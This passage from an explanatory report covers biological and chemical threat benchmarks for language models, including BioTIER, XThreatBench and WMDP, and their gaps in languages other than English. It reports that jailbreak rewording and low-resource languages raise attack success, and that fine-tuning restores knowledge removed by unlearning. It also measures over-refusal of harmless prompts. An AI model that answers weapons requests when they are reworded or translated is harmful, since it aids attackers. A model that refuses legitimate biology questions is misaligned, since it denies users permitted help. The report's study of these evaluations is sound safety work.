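# Biological and Chemical Threat Benchmarks for Language Models and Their Coverage of Languages Other Than English

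## What threat benchmarks measure and why language matters

A biological or chemical threat benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing how much different language models could contribute to a weapon. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model that can help a student work through a failed experiment has also learned from writing about dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals, and developers want to know before a release how it could help someone who means harm. They group these risks under CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRNE adds explosives). Developers include the results in the reports that accompany new models and use them when deciding whether and how to release the models.

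Nearly all of these tests are in English. Whether that matters depends on what they measure, and people use "threat evaluation" for several different kinds of measurement.

### Four measurements under one name

Suppose baking bread were a dangerous subject that a model's developer had forbidden. A tester could give the model a multiple-choice exam on yeast and gluten, or describe a loaf that came out flat and ask what went wrong. She could ask the model to teach her to bake bread and see whether it declines. She could also take two hundred people who have never baked, give half of them the model, and count the edible loaves each group makes.

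A model might score 95% on a knowledge test but refuse every request for instructions, so it would not help users carry out the task. Another might pass the test and discuss the subject freely, yet its users might still fail because they didn't mention a problem with their working conditions that they didn't know was relevant.

Evaluations of biological and chemical threats include tests of hazardous knowledge, meaning scientific knowledge that would help someone make or use a weapon. Others test whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems or whether it refuses harmful requests, and uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinctions in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also separates benchmarks from controlled studies in its December 2024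 taxonomy, because a benchmark tests a model while a controlled study tests what people can do with one.

A model can have hazardous knowledge and still refuse some requests for it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 86.3% of the biology questions in WMDP, an English multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and refused only 0.6% of them. When Marshall and colleagues sent the same model direct requests for high-risk biological information, it refused 47.1% of them. An exam question with four options probably does not look like a request for help, so a knowledge test mostly avoids triggering the model's refusals.

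Beam, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is a recent model with results of all four kinds. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 open-weight models, though the top five were within one point of each other. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on that test. On WMDP's chemistry questions, Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a field that ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. It refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, second among the 13. In a small trial, nearly everyone who used it to plan a piece of laboratory work scored zero. A reader who saw only the pathogen score would consider Beam the most worrying model of the group, even though the trial alone would give them no reason to worry about it.

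### Refusal, over-refusal and attack success

The BioTIER benchmark measures refusal, meaning whether a model declines to answer a request, with 542 prompts. A model should decline 398 of them when they come from the general public. The other 144 are harmless, and many are deliberately borderline. The benchmark includes them because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

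Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Among the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most high-risk prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the high-risk prompts. The trade-off looks milder because the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly declined clustered near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, not in ordinary biology.

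Researchers who attack models usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. This equals 100% minus the refusal rate only if every answer that is not a refusal is harmful. If a model declines 60 of 100 harmful requests, answers 25 with something wrong or useless, and answers 15 with real help, its refusal rate is 60% and its attack success rate is 15%, not 40%. BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a non-refusal, correct or not, and therefore treats its result as an upper bound on the information a user could get. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) points out that when a model adds a warning to its answer or cuts part of it, the label "warned" or "redacted" does not show what information is left. The difference between not refusing and helping should matter most in a language that the model writes badly, where an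 answer can comply with the request and still be gibberish.

Refusal scores also go out of date quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of high-risk prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. Almost all of the July refusals came from the API, while none of the May refusals did. A refusal score therefore describes a product on a particular date, including any filters the company has put around the model.

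### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

The second term is the baseline, which is what people achieve without the model, usually with internet search. If 2 beginners in 100 bake an edible loaf with a search engine alone, and 6 in 100 do so with the model as well, the uplift is 0.04, or four percentage points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines uplift as the gain over public tools alone, and its comparison group had a search engine. On this account, a harmful output does not show uplift by itself, because people may be able to find the same text with a single search.

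*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a rival definition, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, which gives 3 in the bread example. This ratio is easy to grasp, and it makes a tenfold rise visible even when both probabilities are so small that their difference is tiny. But if nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite whether one user in a hundred succeeds with it or ninety-nine do. The difference distinguishes these cases, and multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of additional successes.

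Researchers must choose what counts as success. A study can record only whether each participant succeeded in the end. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for also recording mistakes at each stage of a protocol, since a person who fails at the last step has got further than one who fails at the first. The meaning of "uplift" also varies between papers. In Mahato's paper, it means a change in benchmark results and involves no human participants.

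The Beam trial had no baseline group, so it could not measure uplift. Reflection AI recruited 20 people with no scientific education, gave ten of them Beam and ten a competing model, Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a laboratory plan with no other source of help. An expert gave zero to the plans of nine Beam users and eight Kimi users. Nobody worked with internet search alone, so the results only allow a comparison between the two models. The company nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

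That conclusion has some basis. Uplift cannot exceed the probability of success with the model, so if almost nobody succeeds with it, uplift must be small whatever the baseline is. But ten people are too few to show that almost nobody succeeds, because zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. Grading a plan also doesn't test whether someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

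A model's own score also does not show how well a person would do with its help. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether such a model would let a novice do anything in a laboratory that they could not do without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Some of this gap may come from how people phrase their questions, which is one way language matters.

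### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a great deal of text available for training a model. English has the most, followed by Chinese, Spanish, German and some others. A low-resource language has little, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers but usually counts as low-resource.

A language model gains its knowledge from a very large body of text, and it can often use in one language what it learned in another. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples, mostly in English. Knowledge and refusal can therefore weaken at different rates in other languages. If refusal weakens faster, the model answers requests in Hausa that it would refuse in English. The model may also agree to help but produce nothing useful, if its knowledge weakens faster. We cannot tell from an English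 score which of these happens.

The baseline for measuring uplift also varies by language. Someone who can search the web only in Hausa probably finds less technical material than someone who searches in English, so a mediocre answer from a model could help them more. A model could therefore perform worse in a language than in English and still provide more uplift there.

### Three ways to write an item in another language

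To measure any of this, researchers need test items in the other language, which they can get in three ways. A harmless English item, for example, might be about a dense loaf baked at 350 degrees Fahrenheit with all-purpose flour from an Ohio supermarket.

Translation into Korean changes an item's language but not its scenario, so a baking item set in Ohio still refers to Ohio, Fahrenheit and a grade of flour that the Korean reader's shop does not sell. Transcreation also replaces places, institutions and other local references, so the item uses Celsius and a Korean grade of flour. In native authoring, a Korean speaker writes the item from scratch and may cover something that no American item would have covered, such as making bread in a rice cooker because the flat has no oven.

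Translation changes only the language of an item, so if a model does worse in Korean, the language is the likely cause, although stilted phrasing can also affect the score. Transcreated items read more like what a real person would type, but they change both the language and the setting, and either could explain a difference in scores. Items written by native authors are closest to real use but have no English equivalent for comparison. The choice of method matters for weapons-related items because a request that names a local supplier or regulator may be more useful to an attacker, and harder for a model to recognise, than the same request with American details.

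### Model judges and kappa

A benchmark run can produce tens of thousands of answers. Most researchers grade them with a model judge, a language model that reads the request, the answer and a grading rule and returns a verdict. Mahato notes that these verdicts vary with the wording of the rule, the order and length of the answers, and the judge's model family.

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other judges. Many report the result as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

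The three models that graded BioTIER answers for Marshall and colleagues were unanimous on about 96% of them. This figure is raw agreement, not a kappa of 0.96. Reflection AI ran the same English prompts with a different jury and found a refusal rate of 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 47.1% in the original paper. The 14-point gap gives a rough indication of how much the setup matters, but the change of judges may not explain all of it. The two teams ran the model separately with their own settings, and in Reflection AI's run gpt-oss-120b was on the jury that graded its own answers. When answers are in another language, a judge has to understand that language as well as the biology.

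### Why the test sets are private

An information hazard is the risk that publishing information, such as a test question or its answer, will help someone do harm. A good question about a dangerous procedure reveals which step is difficult, and the answer key explains how to get past it. For this reason, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers its prompts only to developers and verified researchers, on request. The paper also reports that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme, but it does not name the theme. Keeping test questions private also helps prevent models from training on them, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

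Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure as a compromise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* accepts that information hazards may explain some of the opacity around developers' tests but doubts that they explain all of it. Translating test items into other languages makes secrecy harder to keep, because every translator or online translation service that handles an item could leak it.

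### The gap

The tests with the most biology and chemistry, such as WMDP, are in English. BioTIER did not test prompts in other languages, and SecureBio lists those languages and chemistry among its planned additions. The tests that cover many languages mostly measure other harms. XThreatBench spans twelve languages but has no category for biology or chemistry, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the same shortage of multilingual tests across the field. Combining an English biology score with a multilingual refusal rate does not solve the problem, because neither measures whether a model would refuse a biology request in Hausa or could answer it correctly.

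## XThreatBench: twelve languages and no biology or chemistry category

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) introduced XThreatBench, a set of 3,000 harmful requests in twelve languages. The researchers built it to test their method, also called Soteria, for making a model safer in many languages, because they considered the existing test sets too narrow. Unlike an English biology test, XThreatBench covers many languages but has no biology or chemistry category.

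### The ten categories

None of XThreatBench's ten categories covers biological or chemical weapons. The categories are sexual content, child exploitation, hate speech, physical harm, cyber threats, economic fraud, privacy violations, deception, political manipulation and illegal activities. Banerjee and colleagues based them on Meta's usage policy and describe XThreatBench as a benchmark of "general harm".

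A request about a poison could still fall under physical harm, and one about obtaining a restricted material could fall under illegal activities. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how many such prompts there are, but there cannot be many, because the two categories together hold 50 prompts in each language. The published results would not give a usable score for these prompts anyway, because they are broken down by language and model, not by subject.

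The omission probably comes from basing XThreatBench on a general usage policy, since its first author had already worked with weapons questions. Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), includes earlier experiments on harmful requests with separate categories for biotechnology and for chemical and biological weapons.

### How the prompts were chosen

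Each of the ten categories has 25 prompts in each of the twelve languages, which makes 250 prompts per language and 3,000 in total. Banerjee and colleagues checked the prompts using "partial human intervention", filtering by OpenAI's GPT-4, and a toxicity score from the Perspective API. They do not say how many people took part, what share of the prompts those people read, or what GPT-4 had to look for.

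XThreatBench includes only prompts that score at least 0.75 for toxicity on the Perspective API, a Google service for moderating online comments. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the probability that a reader would find the text rude or disrespectful enough to leave the conversation.

This makes sense for hate speech, but it would work badly for biology or chemistry. Suppose again that baking bread were the forbidden subject. A request for help with a loaf "to make those idiots suffer" would probably score high because it contains an insult and a threat. Someone who is actually baking would be more likely to write that the dough stops rising after forty minutes at 24 degrees and ask whether to add yeast. That question is polite, so it would score close to zero and the filter would discard it.

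A calmly worded technical question about a weapon would tend to fail the filter for the same reason, even if the answer were dangerous. If Banerjee and colleagues had included a biology category, it would have contained openly malicious requests and few of the questions a competent attacker would ask. The filter probably also makes the existing prompts easier to refuse, because a model can refuse them based on their hostile tone alone.

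### How the other eleven languages were made

Banerjee and colleagues do not explain how they produced the non-English prompts. They write that the benchmark ensures "native linguistic authenticity" and criticise earlier research for relying on translated English queries, which suggests that they did something other than plain translation. But they name no native authors, translators or translation software for XThreatBench. They mention Google Translate only for filling in languages missing from MultiJail and XSafety, two older multilingual test sets they also used. By contrast, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) names the translation model that produced its own eight-language test set.

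Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether the same 25 requests were used in every language, and the total of 3,000 is consistent with either possibility. A worse result in Telugu therefore cannot be attributed to the language, because the Telugu prompts may not be translations of the English ones.

### The safety method

Soteria changes a model's weights directly. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Banerjee and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to simple tasks in a given language, such as naming a country's capital. They then trained a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers, and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the chosen heads in the original model. This alters about 3% of the weights and barely affects scores on general knowledge tests.

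### Results by language

Banerjee and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, each with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives each model's attack success rate in per cent, before and after applying a version of Soteria that uses one set of heads for all languages. The results by language for the version that treats each language separately appear only in a bar chart.

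| Language | Resource level | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 21 → 13 | 14 → 9 | 16 → 10 | 7 → 2 |
| Chinese | high | 25 → 18 | 12 → 4 | 26 → 13 | 12 → 12 |
| Spanish | high | 22 → 12 | 12 → 9 | 18 → 4 | 9 → 7 |
| French | high | 18 → 10 | 11 → 5 | 23 → 18 | 14 → 7 |
| German | high | 21 → 10 | 10 → 6 | 16 → 16 | 6 → 5 |
| Hindi | medium | 17 → 17 | 14 → 13 | 26 → 15 | 13 → 11 |
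| Arabic | medium | 29 → 23 | 15 → 10 | 30 → 26 | 14 → 18 |
| Thai | medium | 23 → 13 | 18 → 18 | 24 → 23 | 5 → 16 |
| Bulgarian | medium | 29 → 22 | 14 → 10 | 30 → 14 | 14 → 16 |
| Bengali | low | 28 → 18 | 13 → 13 | 25 → 8 | 14 → 17 |
| Tamil | low | 20 → 19 | 22 → 22 | 6 → 2 | 10 → 6 |
| Telugu | low | 13 → 11 | 18 → 13 | 5 → 0 | 12 → 18 |

Before treatment, the models do not clearly give more harmful answers in low-resource languages. Averaged over the four models, the rate of harmful answers is about 16% in the high-resource languages, 20% in the medium-resource ones and 16% in the low-resource ones. Qwen2's rate rises from 12% to 15% to 18% across these groups, but Mistral's falls, and Llama 3.1 gives fewer harmful answers in Telugu than in English.

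The paper's text doesn't match its table. Banerjee and colleagues call low-resource languages the most vulnerable and put their rates before treatment at 25–30%, but only two of the twelve low-resource figures in the table fall in that range, both for Bengali. They put high-resource languages at about 25–35%, while the table shows 6% to 26%. They also describe Mistral as comparatively less vulnerable in the medium-resource languages, although it has the highest average of the four models there. The thesis repeats both the text and the table. Banerjee and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, but the table is probably more reliable because it gives a figure for every language.

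Mistral's 5% in Telugu and 6% in Tamil are the lowest rates for those languages, but they may not be a sign of safety. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found similarly low rates for some small models in languages such as Swahili and attributed them to the models' inability to write coherent text. An incoherent answer is useless to an attacker, and a grader will probably mark it as safe. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) counts invalid answers as failures along with unsafe ones. Mistral's Telugu score could be much worse under that rule. Even without Mistral, though, the gap between languages is not large, with averages of 14% for high-resource languages and 17% for low-resource ones.

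Treatment lowers the rate in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and language, leaves it unchanged in six and raises it in five. All five increases are for Phi-3.5, in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu. Phi-3.5's average rate across all twelve languages is about 11% both before and after treatment, but its English rate falls from 7% to 2%, so testing this model only in English would have made the treatment look successful.

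The benefit is also uneven across the other models. For the four together, the average falls from 16% to 10% in high-resource languages and from 16% to 12% in low-resource ones, so the treatment creates a small gap between them. In the thesis, Banerjee adds a control in which the method alters randomly chosen heads. For Llama 3.1, altering the heads Soteria selects works better than altering random ones at every resource level. For Qwen2, the selection helps only in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, its figure is 16% with no treatment, with random heads and with Soteria.

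In these tests, language affects the rate of harmful answers less than the wording of the request does. When Banerjee and colleagues used a known method to reword harmful requests, Llama 3.1's rate rose from 20–25% to 44–46% across all three language resource levels. The choice of test set has a similar effect on the rate. Untreated Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 21% of the English prompts in XThreatBench, 43% in MultiJail and 12% in XSafety.

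### What the grader left out

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. Banerjee and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it violates the usage policies of OpenAI or Meta, but they told GPT-4o to judge, more loosely, whether a text "adheres to ethical standards". A nasty joke could fail the ethical test without violating either company's policies. Neither standard requires the answer to be correct or useful, so instructions that would never work can still count as a successful attack.

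GPT-4o's own content filter sometimes stopped it from grading an answer, and Banerjee and colleagues left those cases out of the calculation. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers to 250 prompts, a rate of 20%. If the filter blocks the grading of 20 harmful answers and no others, the measured rate falls to 30 out of 230, or 13%. If it blocks the grading of 20 harmless answers instead, the rate rises to 50 out of 230, or 22%.

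The worst answers are presumably the most likely to set off the filter, so the published rates are probably too low. Banerjee and colleagues do not report the number of exclusions, so the size of the error is unknown. The filter may also remove a larger share of harmful answers in English than in Telugu, which would make English look safer by comparison. GPT-4o's grading may also be less accurate in some languages. *Minionese* (2026), a later multilingual benchmark, tries to reduce this problem by translating answers into English before grading them.

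### How precise the rates are

With 250 prompts per language, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Phi-3.5's rise from 5% to 16% in Thai is too large to be chance. Its rise from 14% to 18% in Arabic could be chance, and so could the difference between Llama 3.1's 21% in English and 28% in Bengali, at least if the prompts in the two languages are independent.

Comparisons within a single category are much weaker. If a model gives 10 harmful answers to the 25 prompts on, say, physical harm in Hindi, its observed rate is 40%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, starts from the observed rate p, the number of prompts n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

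interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 25, this gives a range from about 23% to 59%. If the same model gives 5 harmful answers to the 25 prompts on privacy, its rate there is 20%, with an interval from about 9% to 39%. Although the first observed rate is twice the second, the data are compatible with no difference between the categories. A researcher would need about 80 prompts in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 40%.

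Pooling a category across the twelve languages gives 300 prompts, but they are not 300 independent tests if they are the same 25 requests in each language. A model that fails to recognise a request as harmful in Spanish will often fail in French too, so the precision of the pooled result would fall between that of 25 and 300 independent prompts. This again depends on how the authors made the non-English versions.

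### Later use

Banerjee and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. Banerjee's thesis, defended that December, is the only other work known to use the benchmark, and it reports the same four models. Other papers on the same problem use different tests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses MultiJail and another existing set, while *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* uses its own translations of 313 English prompts. Without results from other teams, nobody has checked whether a different judge would produce similar rates, and there are no scores for current models.

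Newer models can behave very differently. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) ran a larger set of open models on another translated test of harmful requests. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had an attack success rate of 0.4% or less in Chinese, Arabic, Bulgarian and Bengali, compared with 12% to 15% for Qwen2 in the same languages on XThreatBench. The prompts and grading differ, so the drop does not measure progress, but the old figures clearly cannot be used as estimates for current models.

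The same results also give reason not to conclude from XThreatBench that language makes little difference. Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests in Chinese and 25% in Bengali. Among the four models in XThreatBench, the largest difference between Chinese and Bengali is three percentage points.

XThreatBench's scores therefore support the fairly narrow claim that, early in 2025, four small models answered a noticeable share of openly malicious requests in all twelve languages, and that this share varied at least as much between models as between groups of languages. The scores don't directly measure how models respond to requests about weapons. A model that refuses a hateful or threatening message in Bengali may do so because of the message's tone, which a polite laboratory question would lack.

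Fixing this would require removing the toxicity filter and adding a biology category with many more than the usual 25 prompts. A model that gave no harmful answers to 25 biology requests in Bengali could still give them at a true rate as high as 13%.

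## WMDP: hazardous-knowledge questions in English

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has the biology and chemistry questions that XThreatBench lacks, but they are all in English. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in March 2024 in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Developers were keeping their own tests of weapons knowledge private at the time, so outside researchers had no common way to measure hazardous knowledge or to check whether a method for removing it worked. WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so grading needs no model judge and random guessing scores about 25%.

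### How the questions avoid the hazard itself

Because WMDP is public, its questions could themselves be an information hazard. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing questions about subjects close to the hazard, assuming that a model with the surrounding knowledge probably has the dangerous knowledge too. Some questions cover an earlier step, some a similar but less dangerous subject, and some a single component. A similar test of whether a model knows how to bake bread could ask how yeast feeds on sugar, how to make pizza dough, or how long to knead, without including a bread recipe.

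Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from threat models that describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model could help. In biology, these steps are choosing an agent, then designing, producing, testing and releasing it. In chemistry, they run from obtaining materials to deploying the finished weapon. Each question is one an attacker might face during these steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

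Li and colleagues then removed questions too sensitive to publish, immediately dropping any that an expert flagged. Two more specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information. With help from outside lawyers, the team also assessed the set against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information as well as goods.

This process leaves gaps in the most dangerous areas. Li and colleagues left out some areas of biology that they thought unwise to list publicly, and on releasing a pandemic pathogen they included only questions about historical attacks. The largest group of chemistry questions, 130 of 412 by their count, covers general knowledge.

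The WMDP paper tests whether its public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, using 122 biology questions that were kept private because they were too sensitive. Two open models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training to remove hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in, but the evidence comes from only two models, and the private questions had the same writers and format as the public ones.

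Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions and 412 chemistry questions, while the versions Meta and Amazon used for their 2026 reports have 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Scores from different years may therefore not cover exactly the same questions.

### What a score can show

A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

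A high score can also come from memorisation. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. The questions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them too.

Li and colleagues suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger closer examination of a model, for example by biosecurity experts, but they did not set the threshold. Recent models score so high on the biology questions that almost any sensible threshold would now flag all of them.

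### Scores in 2026

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 95% intervals. The first four rows come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which compares Code World Model (CWM), a model for writing and reasoning about code, with three other open models from 2025. The Nova scores come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which tests a reasoning model. Reflection AI reported Beam's chemistry score. The intervals for the Nova models and Beam are based only on the score and the number of questions.

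| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |
| Nova Premier | 84 ± 2.0 | 66 ± 4.6 |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 82 ± 2.1 | 71 ± 4.4 |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 82 ± 2.1 | 63 ± 4.7 |
| Beam | – | 62.4 ± 4.7 |

Small differences between developers' scores mean little, because each developer sets up the test differently. Meta tried several system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and reported the best result. It also used a second model to extract answers that Llama 4 Maverick and CWM had given in the wrong format. Amazon ran Nova 2.0 Lite at three levels of reasoning effort and reported the highest score.

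The biology questions no longer separate the better models. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are a tenth of a point apart. The questions did distinguish small models from large ones in 2024, when Li and colleagues measured 65.5% for Zephyr 7B, 76.3% for Yi 34B and 81.6% for GPT-4. Now even CWM, a fairly small model built for code, comes within four points of that GPT-4 score. Nova 2.0 Lite and Nova 1.0 Pro tie on the biology questions, but on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Nova 2.0 Lite scores 24% and Nova 1.0 Pro scores 11%. Reflection AI assessed Beam's biological knowledge with four other tests, including one on which the 13 models ranged from 43% to 59%.

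The chemistry questions still separate models to some extent. The intervals for Llama 4 Maverick and CWM do not overlap, and the best and worst models in Reflection AI's comparison were almost 20 points apart. GPT-4 scored 59.7% in 2024, so scores have risen more in chemistry than in biology, and they still have more room to rise. But with 408 questions, two models' scores must differ by about six points before the difference is clearly more than chance, unless researchers compare the models' answers question by question.

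### What translation does to a score

Li and colleagues describe no version of WMDP in a language other than English and report no scores on one. Any estimate of how much a model's score would fall in Hindi or Hausa must therefore be indirect.

The closest available guide is MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, which is a four-option exam covering school and university subjects. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used parts of it in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, a paper about removing knowledge. Before they removed anything, they measured the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning one with some additional training:

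| Language | High-school chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 84% |
| Italian | 80% | 62% |
| French | 78% | 63% |
| Spanish | 74% | 66% |
| Portuguese | 74% | 58% |
| German | 68% | 58% |
| Hindi | 64% | 23% |

Scores fall from English to Hindi by 22 points in chemistry and by 61 points in history and law, where the Hindi score is no better than guessing. Chemistry scores may fall less because formulas and numbers look much the same in every language. WMDP is also technical, so the chemistry column is probably the better guide to how much its scores would fall. A larger model would probably lose less than this one. But there is much more Hindi text about school chemistry than about advanced virology, so the loss on WMDP's biology questions could be greater.

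Some of the loss on a translated test can come from the translation itself. Suppose a question asks which ingredient makes a particular cake rise, and the options include baking soda and baking powder. If a translator uses the same word for both, nobody can reliably answer the question. When this happens to a share f of the questions and the model guesses among four options on each of them, its score falls from s to:

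new score = (1 − f) × s + f × 0.25

Suppose a model scores 86% in English, and translation makes 5% of the questions unanswerable. If the model guesses among the four options on those questions, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.83. This is three points lower than its English score, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

The loss depends on how the translation goes wrong. In the cake example, the model might rule out the other two options and guess correctly half the time, which would reduce the loss to 1.8 points. If a mistranslation makes a wrong option look right, the model could miss every affected question and lose 4.3 points.

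WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so two independent scores in the mid-80s need to differ by only about 2.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. If translation errors alone lowered a model's score by three points in Korean, a researcher could wrongly report that the model has significantly less biology knowledge in that language.

By the same formula, translation errors alone would have to make 36% of the Hindi chemistry questions unanswerable to produce the 22-point gap with English. A translation that bad would be hard to miss, so most of the gap is probably due to the model's weaker Hindi. The eight-point gap in French would require 13%, which is still a lot but less implausible.

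### Unlearning

Li and colleagues also built WMDP to test unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, so anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Unlearning would be especially useful if refusals are weaker in Hausa than in English, but only if the knowledge is gone in Hausa as well.

Their method, called CUT, works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Li and colleagues recorded the activations for a prompt telling the model that it was a novice in a subject, then subtracted those for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. The result is a direction, h, that leads from expert to novice. They then trained the model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, the training moved the activations in the novice direction, and on harmless text it kept them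 close to where they had been. The training minimises this quantity, averaged over many texts:

loss = ‖M′(hazardous) − (M(hazardous) + c·h)‖² + α‖M′(harmless) − M(harmless)‖²

M stands for the original model's activations and M′ for those of the model in training. The constant c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. For biology, the hazardous text was research papers that the writers had used for the WMDP questions, and the harmless text was from Wikipedia. Later studies credit Li and colleagues with a closely related method called RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction.

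CUT reduced WMDP biology scores almost to the level of guessing:

| Model | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 52.4 → 22.9 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 88.2 → 81.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |

The models kept their general knowledge fairly well, but they also lost ordinary virology that a student or doctor might need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh this kind of damage.

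They also checked whether CUT had only hidden the knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to find the correct answers in the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that quickly got past the original Yi model's refusals produced only gibberish from the unlearned one, although they tried it on just one biology question and one cybersecurity question. But when they fine-tuned another unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered, so CUT offers little protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

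Krishna and colleagues list refusal training, content filters and monitoring as safeguards for Nova 2.0 Lite, but not unlearning. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training text, but deferred filters for specific harms until future models. One would expect high WMDP scores from models whose developers rely mainly on refusals and content filters.

### Whether removal in one language holds in others

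Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this question in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They tested 174 language–script pairs (a language in a particular writing system), 101 of them low-resource. The study used non-hazardous material, mainly questions about invented authors, which a model could not have learned before the experiment, but also other material such as short stories and real biographies.

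The researchers used three small models, each with three or four billion parameters. They made a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages and taught it these facts in that language only. They then applied three unlearning methods in the same language, stopping each one once it had removed about 95% of what the copy had gained, and tested the copies in the other languages.

To measure removal, they compared three versions of a model by the probability each gave to the correct answer. One version had learned the facts, one had learned and then unlearned them, and one had never seen them. Removal is the share of the gain that has disappeared:

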